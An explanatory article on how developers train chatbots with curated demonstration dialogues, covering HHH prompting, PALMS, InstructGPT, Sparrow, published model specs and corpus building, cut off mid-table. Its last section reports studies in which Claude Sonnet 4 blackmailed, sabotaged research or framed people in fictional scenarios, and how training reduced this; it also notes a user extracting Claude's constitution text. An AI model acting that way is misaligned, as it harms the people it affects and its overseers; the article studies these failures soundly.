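# Training chatbots on example dialogues: how curated demonstrations shape behaviour, and what they cannot guarantee

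## From text predictor to assistant

Training on example dialogues is one of the main ways developers turn a large language model, a program that predicts text, into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. They collect or write conversations in which an assistant answers people well, then train the model further on them until it gives similar replies. Each example is called a demonstration, and the curated collection is called a demonstration corpus. Before this, the model has already been trained on far more general text, and much of what the method can and cannot do depends on what that text contained.

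### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed vocabulary lists every token the model can read or write. Beam, an open model from Reflection, has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Common English words usually get one token each, while words from languages that were scarce in the text used to build the vocabulary split into several. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) measured this on an NVIDIA model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. The average Tamil word took 3.8 tokens at first, and 2.3 after they added 32,000 entries for Indian languages.

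Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At each position in a huge general collection of text, the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where each term is the logarithm of the probability of the actual token given everything before it. To raise that sum across trillions of tokens, a model has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and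 the habits of many kinds of writer, but the sum does not measure whether a text is kind, useful or correct.

A model that has finished pretraining and has had no training as an assistant is a base model.

### One question, several plausible continuations

A base model given the words "How do I fix this error?" continues with text that might plausibly follow them, which may not be an answer. On a question-and-answer site, the text after such a question is often an explanation with a few lines of code. On a bad-tempered forum, it may be an insult or advice to search for the answer yourself. Sometimes the same poster asks more questions, such as whether the graphics card is at fault or whether reinstalling would help. On a troubleshooting page, the question could be a heading followed by another heading.

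All of these are fair predictions, so a base model that continues the question with an insult is doing what it was trained to do. The example is invented, but pretraining data does contain these kinds of text. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used pretraining data that included Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and logs of Ubuntu chat channels, where Linux users ask one another for help in real time. Most of the rest was filtered web pages and books.

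The probabilities depend on all the text before the question. If that text shows a patient expert answering one person after another, a patient answer becomes the most likely continuation. So the remedy is to show the model what a useful assistant says, and the simplest way to do this doesn't change the model's weights.

### The 2021 assistant prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a 4,600-word prompt in front of the user's message. It consisted of a short description of an AI assistant and 14 fictional conversations with it. The full text is on the code-sharing site GitHub, in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. HHH stands for "helpful, honest, harmless".

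In one conversation, which is close to the error question, a user wants to turn a dictionary of dictionaries into a single dictionary. The assistant asks whether this is about the programming language Python, restates the problem, checks which character should join the keys, supplies the code and invites the user to come back if it fails. In another, the user asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996. The assistant recommends looking it up, and when the user turns out to have no internet access, it offers what it can recall and asks the user to double-check.

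Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before any tests existed, and this shows in places. The conversations are good examples of manner, but their accuracy is uneven. When a user wrongly says that Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the US constitution, the assistant does not correct the mistake. When another user asks why Python has that name, the assistant guesses that the name is arbitrary, but it comes from Monty Python.

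The prompt worked better than its casual origin would suggest. The researchers wrote about 200 test items, each a choice between a better and a worse reply. The prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models generally scored higher. Scores rose even on the items about harm, although no conversation in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models apparently picked up a general character, or persona, from the 14 conversations.

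Paid raters made about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons between models. They preferred the full fourteen-conversation prompt to a prompt with a single conversation 56% of the time for a model with 13 billion weights and 53% of the time for one with 52 billion. They never judged a model with no prompt, because such a model would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The figures therefore show a modest benefit from adding the other thirteen conversations, but they don't measure the effect of the first.

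The second result concerns toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language as scored by an automatic detector. The researchers had models continue 1,000 sentence openings. Average toxicity rose with model size when the models had no prompt, but the larger models scored clearly lower with it. Some of this improvement may come from how the task was worded, because the prompted models were asked to help complete each opening with "something non-toxic", while the plain models received only the opening.

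The same experiment showed that a prompted model is still continuing a transcript, including the other speaker's lines. Unless the researchers stopped it, the model continued past its own answer and wrote the human's next line too, typically a cheerful thank-you. These thank-yous lowered the measured toxicity by more than the prompt did, so the researchers had to block them.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

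The 2021 models could take in 8,192 tokens at once, and the long assistant prompt left about 1,500 of them for the conversation. Supervised fine-tuning removes the need for this prompt by putting the examples into the model's weights. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes this as the same next-word training, continued on a smaller set of curated dialogues. In effect, it raises the probability of the demonstrated replies.

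A prompt gives a model the beginning of a text to continue, while fine-tuning changes which texts the model is likely to produce. Askell and colleagues show the difference with a counting example. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the same list and then given an empty prompt has no particular tendency to begin with 64. It has become more likely to produce lists of that kind, and it will continue counting if someone else starts.

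The prompted model therefore treats the error question as the fifteenth conversation in a series where the first fourteen went well. A model fine-tuned on enough dialogues doesn't need the earlier conversations in its prompt, because a helpful reply has become the usual continuation of any user's question in chat format.

With very few examples, the researchers found that prompting could work better than fine-tuning. They also tried a hybrid called context distillation. They ran the prompted model over other text, half of it general pretraining data and half Stack Exchange questions, and recorded the 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models without the prompt to match those probabilities. On many tests, the resulting models came close to the prompted model, though raters still preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Plain fine-tuning on the 14 conversations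 did worse, but adding two short conversations as a prompt made up much of the difference.

Fine-tuning can use more examples than a prompt, which has to fit into the space the model can read at once. A demonstration corpus can be as large as its makers can afford. However, the model uses the changed weights for everything it does, including tasks unrelated to the examples.

### Demonstrations in a current training run

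Developers now surround fine-tuning with other stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected documents, as standard in the most advanced models. After fine-tuning usually comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and training favours those that score well with people, with another model or on an automatic check. Beam went through all four stages:

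| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount for Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, scientific and other documents | 23.8 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected and rewritten documents, mostly on programming and science | 950 billion tokens in two steps |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | A "short" phase for each of two separate copies |
| Reinforcement learning | The copies' own attempts, with scores | Over 100 million attempts for the programming copy |

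Reflection's researchers specialised one copy of the model in programming and other long technical tasks and the other in conduct, then merged the two. Their *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a limited role for fine-tuning, which is to establish the format of replies and of commands to outside tools, and to introduce behaviours that reinforcement learning can then build on. The demonstrations that govern manner can be a small part of a large corpus. Even for the conduct copy, 58% of the demonstrations were shared with the programming copy. Extended conversations with users made up 15%, safety 1.6%, and examples of when to answer a factual question and when to admit ignorance 0.9%.

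This order is common but not fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a university team's report on a family of open models, describes putting the largest model through reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning it on demonstrations last, to close gaps found in testing. That final round used about 330 billion tokens, close to the 400 billion used for the entire pretraining of the 2021 Anthropic models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as two alternating rounds each of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

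A finished chatbot's behaviour is therefore hard to attribute to the demonstrations alone. Some of the influence comes from earlier training. Reflection filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data, which should have made hostile continuations rarer before the model was trained on any demonstrations. It also rewrote technical passages as tutorials and discussions for midtraining. The K2-Horizon team included instruction-following data in midtraining, along with records of AI agents at work, already in chat format. A current base model may have been trained on many assistant dialogues.

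Reinforcement learning can also undo what fine-tuning taught. Reflection's researchers found that a model's behaviour right after fine-tuning predicts its later behaviour, but that the frequency of a given habit can change dramatically. In their equation, a habit spreads at a rate proportional to g × π × (1 − π), where π is the share of replies that show it and g is its advantage in score over the alternatives. When g is zero, the habit stays as common as the demonstrations left it, and when g is negative, it dies out. If π is zero, the habit cannot spread however well it would have scored, which is a good reason to keep demonstrations in the training sequence. The same reasoning, applied to the scores themselves, predicted the gains across 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

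When Raj and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model questions about passages in Indian languages, it answered in English only 8.7% of the time. After they applied reinforcement learning with rewards that were not based on the answer's language, that share rose to 91.7%. The model could probably still read the passages, because accuracy roughly doubled among the few answers in the right script, although those answers were not a random sample. Anyone who tested only the released model would have wrongly concluded that the demonstrations never taught it to answer in the user's language.

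A fair test of a demonstration corpus therefore compares the model immediately before and after fine-tuning, or compares two models that differ only in the corpus. It should check whether the manner of the replies changes, so that the person with the error message gets help instead of an insult. It should also check whether the change carries over to situations that no example covered, as it seems to have done with harmful requests in 2021, and whether the answers are true. The prompted models of 2021 scored highest on the test items about honesty, yet they made things up when people questioned them freely, and the instructions to raters included warnings about invented information and web addresses. False statements that a model presents as fact are now called hallucinations, and they can occur even in a patient, friendly explanation of the error, for example when the model recommends a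 setting that does not exist.

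## Writing the style guide

Suppose a company hires two writers to produce demonstrations and tells them only to be helpful and polite. One writer answers the error question by sympathising, explaining what an error message is and ending with encouragement. The other sends two lines of code. Both have done what the company asked, and a model trained on their work will learn a mixture of two styles that nobody chose. Developers try to prevent this with a style guide that describes the behaviour they want. It has to settle how long a reply should be, what to do when the user is mistaken and which subjects need special care, and it has to be worded so that different people will apply it in the same way.

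### PALMS: from topics to answers

One early attempt is small enough to follow from beginning to end. It began when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was helping a customer get respectful replies from GPT-3, a family of base models with up to 175 billion weights. OpenAI recounts this in *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), and Solaiman and Dennison describe the resulting procedure in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*.

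They listed sensitive subjects and chose eight categories, from health to terrorism. For each category they wrote a position of a sentence or two on what the model should support or oppose, and gave their reasons. On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, because giving medical advice without a licence can be illegal and bad advice is dangerous. On politics, it should be "nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law". They found injustice so complex that it was difficult to set priorities and positions, but they decided that "lack of a position is still a position".

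A position on a topic still allows many different answers, so the next steps narrowed the choice. Solaiman and Dennison wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten covered categories where the model had done badly at first. They also outlined an answer to each of those ten. In the outline for "Why does my boss yell?", the possible causes include a noisy room, anger and joy, and the right response depends on the user's relationship with the boss. A professional writer turned the outlines into prose and answered the broad questions without outlines. The researchers checked and edited the results.

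Their writing guidelines called for "encyclopedic" answers. An answer had to be factually correct and concise, with no irrelevant points, first person, anecdotes, feelings, contractions or slang. It had to be between 100 and 400 words long, open with a simplified answer and end with a summary. Unlike "be polite", most of these requirements are easy to check, even for someone with no opinion on the subject.

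The finished samples did not follow every rule in the style guide. They ranged from 40 to 340 words. The published answer on what makes a person beautiful is 84 words long and ends without a summary, and another answer contains a contraction.

That other answer also shows a bigger gap. The question is "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" Under the outline, this is a medical matter, so the writer should refer the user to a licensed professional and not recommend alternative treatments. The writer's answer instead addresses the user's safety and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline, without mentioning a doctor. The question belonged to two categories, and the researchers hadn't said which took priority. This writer chose well, but another could have followed the same outline and recommended a dermatologist.

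One of the researchers wrote the first samples herself. The trained model's answers were no better than her samples and tended to be more biased, so the team hired a professional writer. The team chose the number of samples by running small trials on the largest model. Punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question had mostly levelled off by about 60 samples, so they started with 70 to be safe.

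The final set was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes of training data for GPT-3. That is about 0.000021%, or one part in 4.75 million. The percentage OpenAI published, 0.000000211%, is a hundred times too small, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying it by 100.

### What the PALMS tests found

Solaiman and Dennison compared three versions of GPT-3 at each of eight sizes: the base model, a model trained on the 80 samples, and a control model. They trained the control on 100 passages of good prose from books and Wikipedia, which they did not select for any stance. Each model answered each of 40 test questions, five per category, three times. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position, without knowing which model produced it. Only six of the test questions resembled a question in the training set.

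These are the average ratings for the largest model:

| Category | Base model | Trained on the 80 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
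| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Ratings improved most on beauty and likeability, where the position that both are subjective is perhaps the easiest to imitate. They hardly changed on terrorism.

A good rating here means that an answer agrees with OpenAI's position, and a well-rated answer can still contain a harmful remark. One test question comes from a child whose teacher touches them and demands secrecy. The base model told the child not to question the teacher. The trained model called the teacher's behaviour grooming and suggested telling another adult or the police, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison call that remark actively harmful. They picked this answer because its rating was close to the category average.

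The trained models were clearly less hostile. When asked why consent is necessary for sex, the largest base model repeatedly called the user a rapist. The trained model explained consent, though with one piece of crude slang that the writing guidelines would have ruled out. An automatic toxicity detector gave the largest base model the highest average score and the largest trained model the lowest. The control model, trained on ordinary good prose, scored in between, so good prose alone had some effect. But the control passages were not answers to questions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the positions taken in the example answers from the effect of seeing 80 questions properly answered. Eighty bland answers in the same format would have made a better control.

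Training reduced the model's ability only slightly. Solaiman and Dennison report that the largest model stayed within 1% of the base version on 12 of 18 standard tests, though their detailed results show 11 within one percentage point. The biggest drop was 2.1 points, on six-digit addition.

The researchers also looked for biases outside the question format. They had the models complete phrases about women, men, religions and races hundreds of times, and recorded the most common descriptive word for each group. Several slurs disappeared, but new associations took their place, such as "Tomboy" for women in one model. For Muslims, the top word in the largest model changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". In two of the smaller models, it changed from "Numberless" to "Isil" and from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism". A single top word is a noisy measure, and some of these changes may be chance.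 Even so, they suggest that training on approved answers can shift associations in ways the guide's writers never considered.

### InstructGPT: instructions for forty people

A year later OpenAI had about 40 contractors writing demonstrations and ranking replies for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the guide these labellers used for the final evaluation. A good reply had to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and the guide gave examples of each. Being helpful included answering the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it", and not rambling. Being harmless included "treating other humans with kindness, respect and consideration".

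The style guide's example on uncertainty is a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The reply should say that she never did. Answering "It's not totally clear" would sound modest but leave the user believing something false.

Unlike the PALMS positions, these instructions had a rule for conflicts. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. Labellers could still prefer a much more helpful reply that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to imagine which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

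The team also learned to ask labellers narrower questions. At first labellers judged whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone might use the reply. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the question with specific ones, such as whether the reply denigrates a protected class or gives harmful advice. A separate box, "expresses moral judgment", covered lecturing, but labellers ticked it too rarely for the team to compare models on it.

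A published style guide may differ from the one labellers followed when they produced the training data, so anyone judging a corpus needs the guide its writers used. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness in the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse, and that it might then have refused innocent requests as well.

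Labellers who had produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons between replies, and a second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Guessing would give about 50%. So two people with the same instructions preferred different replies in roughly one comparison out of four. Expert researchers on an earlier summarising project agreed about as often, 73% of the time. Yet all 19 labellers who answered a survey said that the instructions were clear. People can find a guide clear and still apply it differently, and its author will only find out by giving several of them the same cases. Disagreement is probably greater for demonstrations, because writing a reply leaves more freedom than choosing one.

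### Sparrow: 23 short rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested directly whether specific rules help. Its chatbot Sparrow used web searches to answer factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) split the goals "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, each understandable on its own.

Several of the rules cover hostility, with separate ones for threats, insults, sexual aggression and attacks on someone's identity. No rule mentions condescension or lecturing. The closest is "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue", which would stop a writer from treating the person with the error message as a beginner. The rule on medicine is a good model. It bans medical advice, offers an alternative (suggesting a doctor) and allows general questions about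 biology and medicine. Without that allowance, a cautious writer might refuse to explain what insulin does.

Glaese and colleagues had raters judge 1,078 conversations against both the specific harm rules and one general rule, not to make statements "that could be considered harmful". They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.53 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59) on whether a reply had broken any specific rule, and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) on whether it had broken the general one. Raters agreed more on the specific rules but still disagreed a good deal, particularly over subtle offences such as microaggressions. They would probably also disagree about a rule against condescension, since so much depends on how a remark comes across.

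The vague rule was still worth having. When raters tried to make the chatbot break it, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

Glaese and colleagues supplemented their written instructions with five to ten practice cases, each with the correct answer and an explanation. Raters worked through these first, and those rating replies had to pass at least 75% of comprehension checks. Even then, they agreed on the best of three replies only 67% of the time. Worked cases like these are best treated as part of the style guide.

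Rules of this kind also have a limitation that recalls the PALMS word lists. Each rule applies to a single reply, so it can miss bias that appears only across many replies. A model can obey the rule on stereotypes every time and still hardly ever mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow's score for favouring stereotypes on one test rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no leaning either way.

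### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish much longer documents. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), described it as guidelines for researchers and data labellers, based partly on the company's earlier labelling instructions. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. It later revised the document, including in February and October 2025. By March 2026, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI was presenting it as a public framework that outsiders could read and debate.

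Anthropic's document first became public in late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training, and published the official version in January 2026. Willison (2026) recounts this in *Claude's new constitution* and gives the official version's length as over 35,000 tokens. That is more than ten times the length of the model's published system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation.

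The main reader of the style guide is now a model rather than a contractor. A model can read all 35,000 tokens before writing each example, while no contractor could keep that much in mind when writing a reply about an error message. *Claude's constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic wrote the text mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it to rank replies and to produce synthetic training data, meaning examples that a model writes.

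Anthropic also makes the constitution the final authority, and all its other guidance should be consistent with it. PALMS had no comparable authority to settle the question about the scar.

### Rules or reasons

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi describes the February 2025 version as a five-level chain of command, in which instructions from a higher level outrank those from a lower one, with specific rules for safety and performance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic, by contrast, is moving away from having its model follow a simple list. Anthropic keeps some absolute bans, such as on help with biological weapons, but otherwise explains what it wants and why. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, it argues that these explanations make training "more likely to cultivate good values".

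A developer can test that prediction by training one model on bare rules and another on the same rules with explanations. The question about the scar shows why reasons help. The rule "Refer medical questions to a doctor" leads to a poor answer there, but someone who knows that the rule exists to keep people from harm will notice the greater danger at home. However, two conscientious readers can reach different replies from the same reasons, and nobody can check reasoning as quickly as a word limit. Sparrow's results also support using specific rules when the readers are people. A sensible guide would use rules for whatever a reviewer can check quickly and give reasons for everything that calls for judgement.

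### One manner or several

An unemotional, encyclopedic tone works well for a question about housing policy but poorly for a frightened user. The PALMS writer dropped it when answering the spouse's question, and began, "It sounds as though you are worried for your safety."

Different customers also want different things. In 2021 OpenAI said that its customers should choose the exact values for their own applications, within the limits of its charter. Ouyang and colleagues wanted refusals to be adjustable for the same reason, and room for customisation was a stated aim of the 2025 Model Spec. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution.

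A guide that allows several styles has to specify what stays the same in all of them. For instance, it might let customers ask for blunt replies but not for insults. The opening text of each demonstration also has to show which style applies, for example by describing the service. Otherwise the model has no cue for which style to use and will blend them.

### When politeness conflicts with candour

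Suppose the person with the error message blames a faulty library, but the mistake is in their own code. A writer who has only been told to be polite may agree with them, or leave the correction until the fourth paragraph. Under the InstructGPT evaluation rules, the reply that agrees would normally rank below a truthful one, because truthfulness matters more than helpfulness and kindness doesn't justify a false statement. A rule that two writers could apply in the same way might be to state the mistake in the first two sentences, describe the code and not the person, and then give the correction.

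The PALMS positions are less helpful here. Under those on human characteristics and on relationships, the model should treat standards as subjective, which is reasonable for beauty but could easily lead it to agree with everyone. When asked "When should I propose?", the trained model replied that there is no right time and that anyone who wants something should "go for it", though it advised waiting if the relationship was in trouble. Raters gave its answers on relationships an average of 4.23.

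A style guide needs separate instructions for questions where people reasonably disagree, questions where the assistant doesn't know, and questions that rest on a false premise. "It depends" is a good answer only to the first kind. A writer who uses it for all three will sound courteous but often mislead.

### Whose norms

Solaiman and Dennison said they did not intend their positions to be universally valid. The positions reflect "one cultural lens", shaped by American law and industry priorities, both of which powerful institutions largely determine. On health, for instance, they oppose presenting traditional herbal medicine as a scientific alternative to medical treatment, and they cite American regulators in support. They worked only in American English, and 74% of their raters were white.

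They answer that other groups should write other positions. Because GPT-3's pretraining data was so broad, they thought a small set of examples could make the model support almost any position, which could be good or bad depending on who writes the examples. They also thought that writing a set for every culture would be a huge task, and that a single set for a large population can drown out the minorities within it. So they wanted members of the affected communities to help decide the positions.

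Later projects involved a wider range of people but did not let them write the guide. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who gave their background, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, but they worked from instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. Ouyang and colleagues say the model was fitted to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and researchers. Sparrow's raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree.

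Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of Claude's constitution, with contributions from many others and from several Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released their documents for anyone to copy and change without asking permission. A group that objects to either document can rewrite it with little effort, but it also needs a model it can train.

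## Collecting and writing the example dialogues

A style guide describes good replies, but training requires examples of them, often many thousands. To produce these, a team chooses the user messages, obtains a reply to each, rewrites the replies that need it, filters out the bad ones, removes duplicates and audits what remains. Models now do much of this work, so a mistake in their instructions can spread through thousands of dialogues before anyone reads one.

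### Choosing the prompts

The user messages, or prompts, determine which situations the corpus covers. If every user in it is calm and explains the problem clearly, the model is not trained to answer someone who swears and pastes half an error message.

Prompts from real people seem to work best. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired human-written prompts with replies from open models and got better results than with model-written prompts. Messages that people had sent to chatbots were especially valuable. To cover another language, the same project translated the English prompts and had models write new replies in that language. This takes little effort, but the prompts still reflect what English speakers ask.

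Collections of real messages are large and repetitive, so much of the work is choosing which to keep. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that the makers of Tulu, an open set of demonstrations, began with 23,327,961 candidate prompts from more than 20 sources and ended with 939,344 examples, about 4% as many. For Beam's extended conversations, Reflection began with WildChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots that runs to August 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, WildChat contains clusters of messages built on the same template, so the researchers kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. Otherwise, one popular template could have influenced the model more than hundreds of people who each asked a single question.

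Real messages may contain few examples of the situations that worry a developer most, but a model can invent as many as the developer wants. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude write prompts about ethical dilemmas and published their guidance for improving its drafts. Some of the invented users opened with "Hi there" or introduced themselves by name. Others wrote long, well-organised messages with far more background than people normally give. The system prompts often claimed that the model had tools or information it could see it lacked. Replies to these prompts usually rejected the premise, and a model trained on such replies could learn to argue with its instructions.

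A team can also choose examples based on the mistakes its model makes. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2.9 million demonstrations from open datasets, then selected 512,000 for a final round of fine-tuning. They first gave the model maths and coding problems with known answers. For each wrong answer, a second model described the mistake and the kind of example that would help. A larger model condensed these descriptions into search queries, and software retrieved the examples that matched them most closely. They still chose half of the maths and coding examples at random to preserve variety.

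This raised the average score on eleven tests to 74.37, from 72.85 for a purely random selection of the same size. None of the tests measures tone, but the same method could also improve a chatbot's manner. A team could send a partly trained model a few hundred messages from angry or confused users, describe what went wrong in the bad replies, and search its pool for examples of those situations handled well.

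### Forum answers: the LIMA corpus

The cheapest good replies are ones that people have already written. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, built a corpus of exactly 1,000 examples, and took three quarters of them from public websites:

| Source | Examples | Average reply, in tokens | Approximate share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 17% |
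| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 17% |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 | 48% |
| Reddit, a forum for story ideas | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | 2% |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the average lengths of prompts and replies. wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the text, so a count of examples can be a misleading guide to how much text each source supplied.

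For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues set aside five niche communities and divided the other 174 into the two groups in the table. To give small communities a fair chance, they sampled with a "temperature" of 3. This usually means that a community's chance of selection is proportional to the cube root of its size, so one that is 1,000 times larger than another supplies only ten times as many questions. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10.

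Automatic filters then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. Software also removed links and images. Reddit needed more manual work because its users often upvote sarcastic comments more than informative ones. The researchers picked 150 stories and poems by hand. They also took 70 questions from a general Reddit forum, but used them only as test prompts because the top answers were unreliable.

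In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples that had passed the quality and style filters, and compared it with one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. ChatGPT graded the models' helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered examples scored about half a point higher. The experiment did not test each filter separately, so the benefit could come mainly from one or two of them.

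The rules have drawbacks for a corpus about manner. They would discard most insulting answers to the error question, which tend to be short, but they would also discard a correct two-line fix. A model trained on what remains will learn to give long answers. Popular questions that are clear from the title also tend to come from people who know how to ask, so confused users hardly appear. Votes are only a rough guide to accuracy too, because an answer about software can keep its high score long after the software has changed.

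Reflection used forum threads differently when it prepared Beam's midtraining documents on command-line work. It kept only threads with an accepted answer. A model rewrote each question to stand on its own and omit personal details, then answered it without seeing the accepted answer. The researchers scored the new answers for correctness and completeness, keeping valid ones even when they took a different approach from the accepted answer. This method uses the forum's knowledge to check the new answers but removes most of the forum's tone.

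### Writers, stronger models and earlier versions

The LIMA researchers wrote 200 answers themselves, including 13 that wholly or partly refuse a malicious request and explain why. They kept the tone uniform, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that a consistent format improved the model. They describe the work as laborious. A paid writer can follow a style guide closely and notice when it doesn't fit, as the PALMS writer did with the frightened spouse, but few teams could pay people to write 939,344 replies.

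Developers therefore often have a stronger model write the replies. For Beam's questions about long documents, Reflection sampled several replies from an open model, scored them against reference answers or written criteria, and kept the best one if it was good enough. These replies are cheap and consistent, but the trained model also picks up the stronger model's habits. It sometimes also picks up facts it didn't learn in pretraining, which can make it more likely to make things up.

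Using a model's own earlier versions to write the examples avoids that last problem. Reflection often used earlier versions of Beam, particularly for replies that should draw on what Beam has learned. Another model's "I don't know" is a poor example, since Beam may be able to answer the question. However, an earlier version can only demonstrate what it already does at least some of the time.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) compares demonstrations from two sources in a game where models try to persuade. It used 614 well-behaved transcripts, written either by the small model being trained or by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. Both kinds proved brittle once reinforcement learning rewarded only the outcome of the game. Still, models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts behaved better than models without demonstrations at the same point in reinforcement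 learning.

The main differences are as follows. The ratings are rough, and careful work can improve any of them.

| Source of replies | Cost | Variety | Consistency | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid or in-house writers | High for every reply | Limited by who the writers are | Good with one writer, harder with forty | Mistakes outside the writer's own field |
| Selected forum answers | Low, apart from selection | Wide range of subjects and voices | Poor without strict filters | Popular answers that are wrong, outdated or joking |
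| A stronger model | Low | Depends on the prompts, as the replies tend to sound alike | High | Its errors and habits, and facts the trained model doesn't know |
| The model's own earlier versions | Low | Limited to what the model can already do | High | Its existing mistakes, unless a separate check catches them |

Most current corpora combine several sources. To teach Beam who made it, for example, Reflection used both handwritten and generated dialogues.

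### Good conduct with and without reasons

A team has to decide what counts as a good reply, however it obtains its replies. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the simplest standard, that the assistant did the right thing, is too low.

Kutasov and colleagues worked on a fault in Claude's conduct rather than its manner. In their test scenarios, the model has a strong goal in a fictional workplace and comes across a chance to achieve it unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

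The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and recorded its replies. Another model discarded every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens. Although every example showed the right decision in a situation much like the test, misconduct fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the scoring model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers think this scoring model was poor at evaluating such situations.

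Next they had Claude write the replies with an extra instruction in the system prompt, which they deleted before training. The 2021 researchers had similarly trained models to behave as if the assistant prompt were still there. The most successful instruction told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. In these replies, the assistant still made the right decision, but now it usually explained its ethical reasons. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers enlarged the set to 85 million tokens.

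| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
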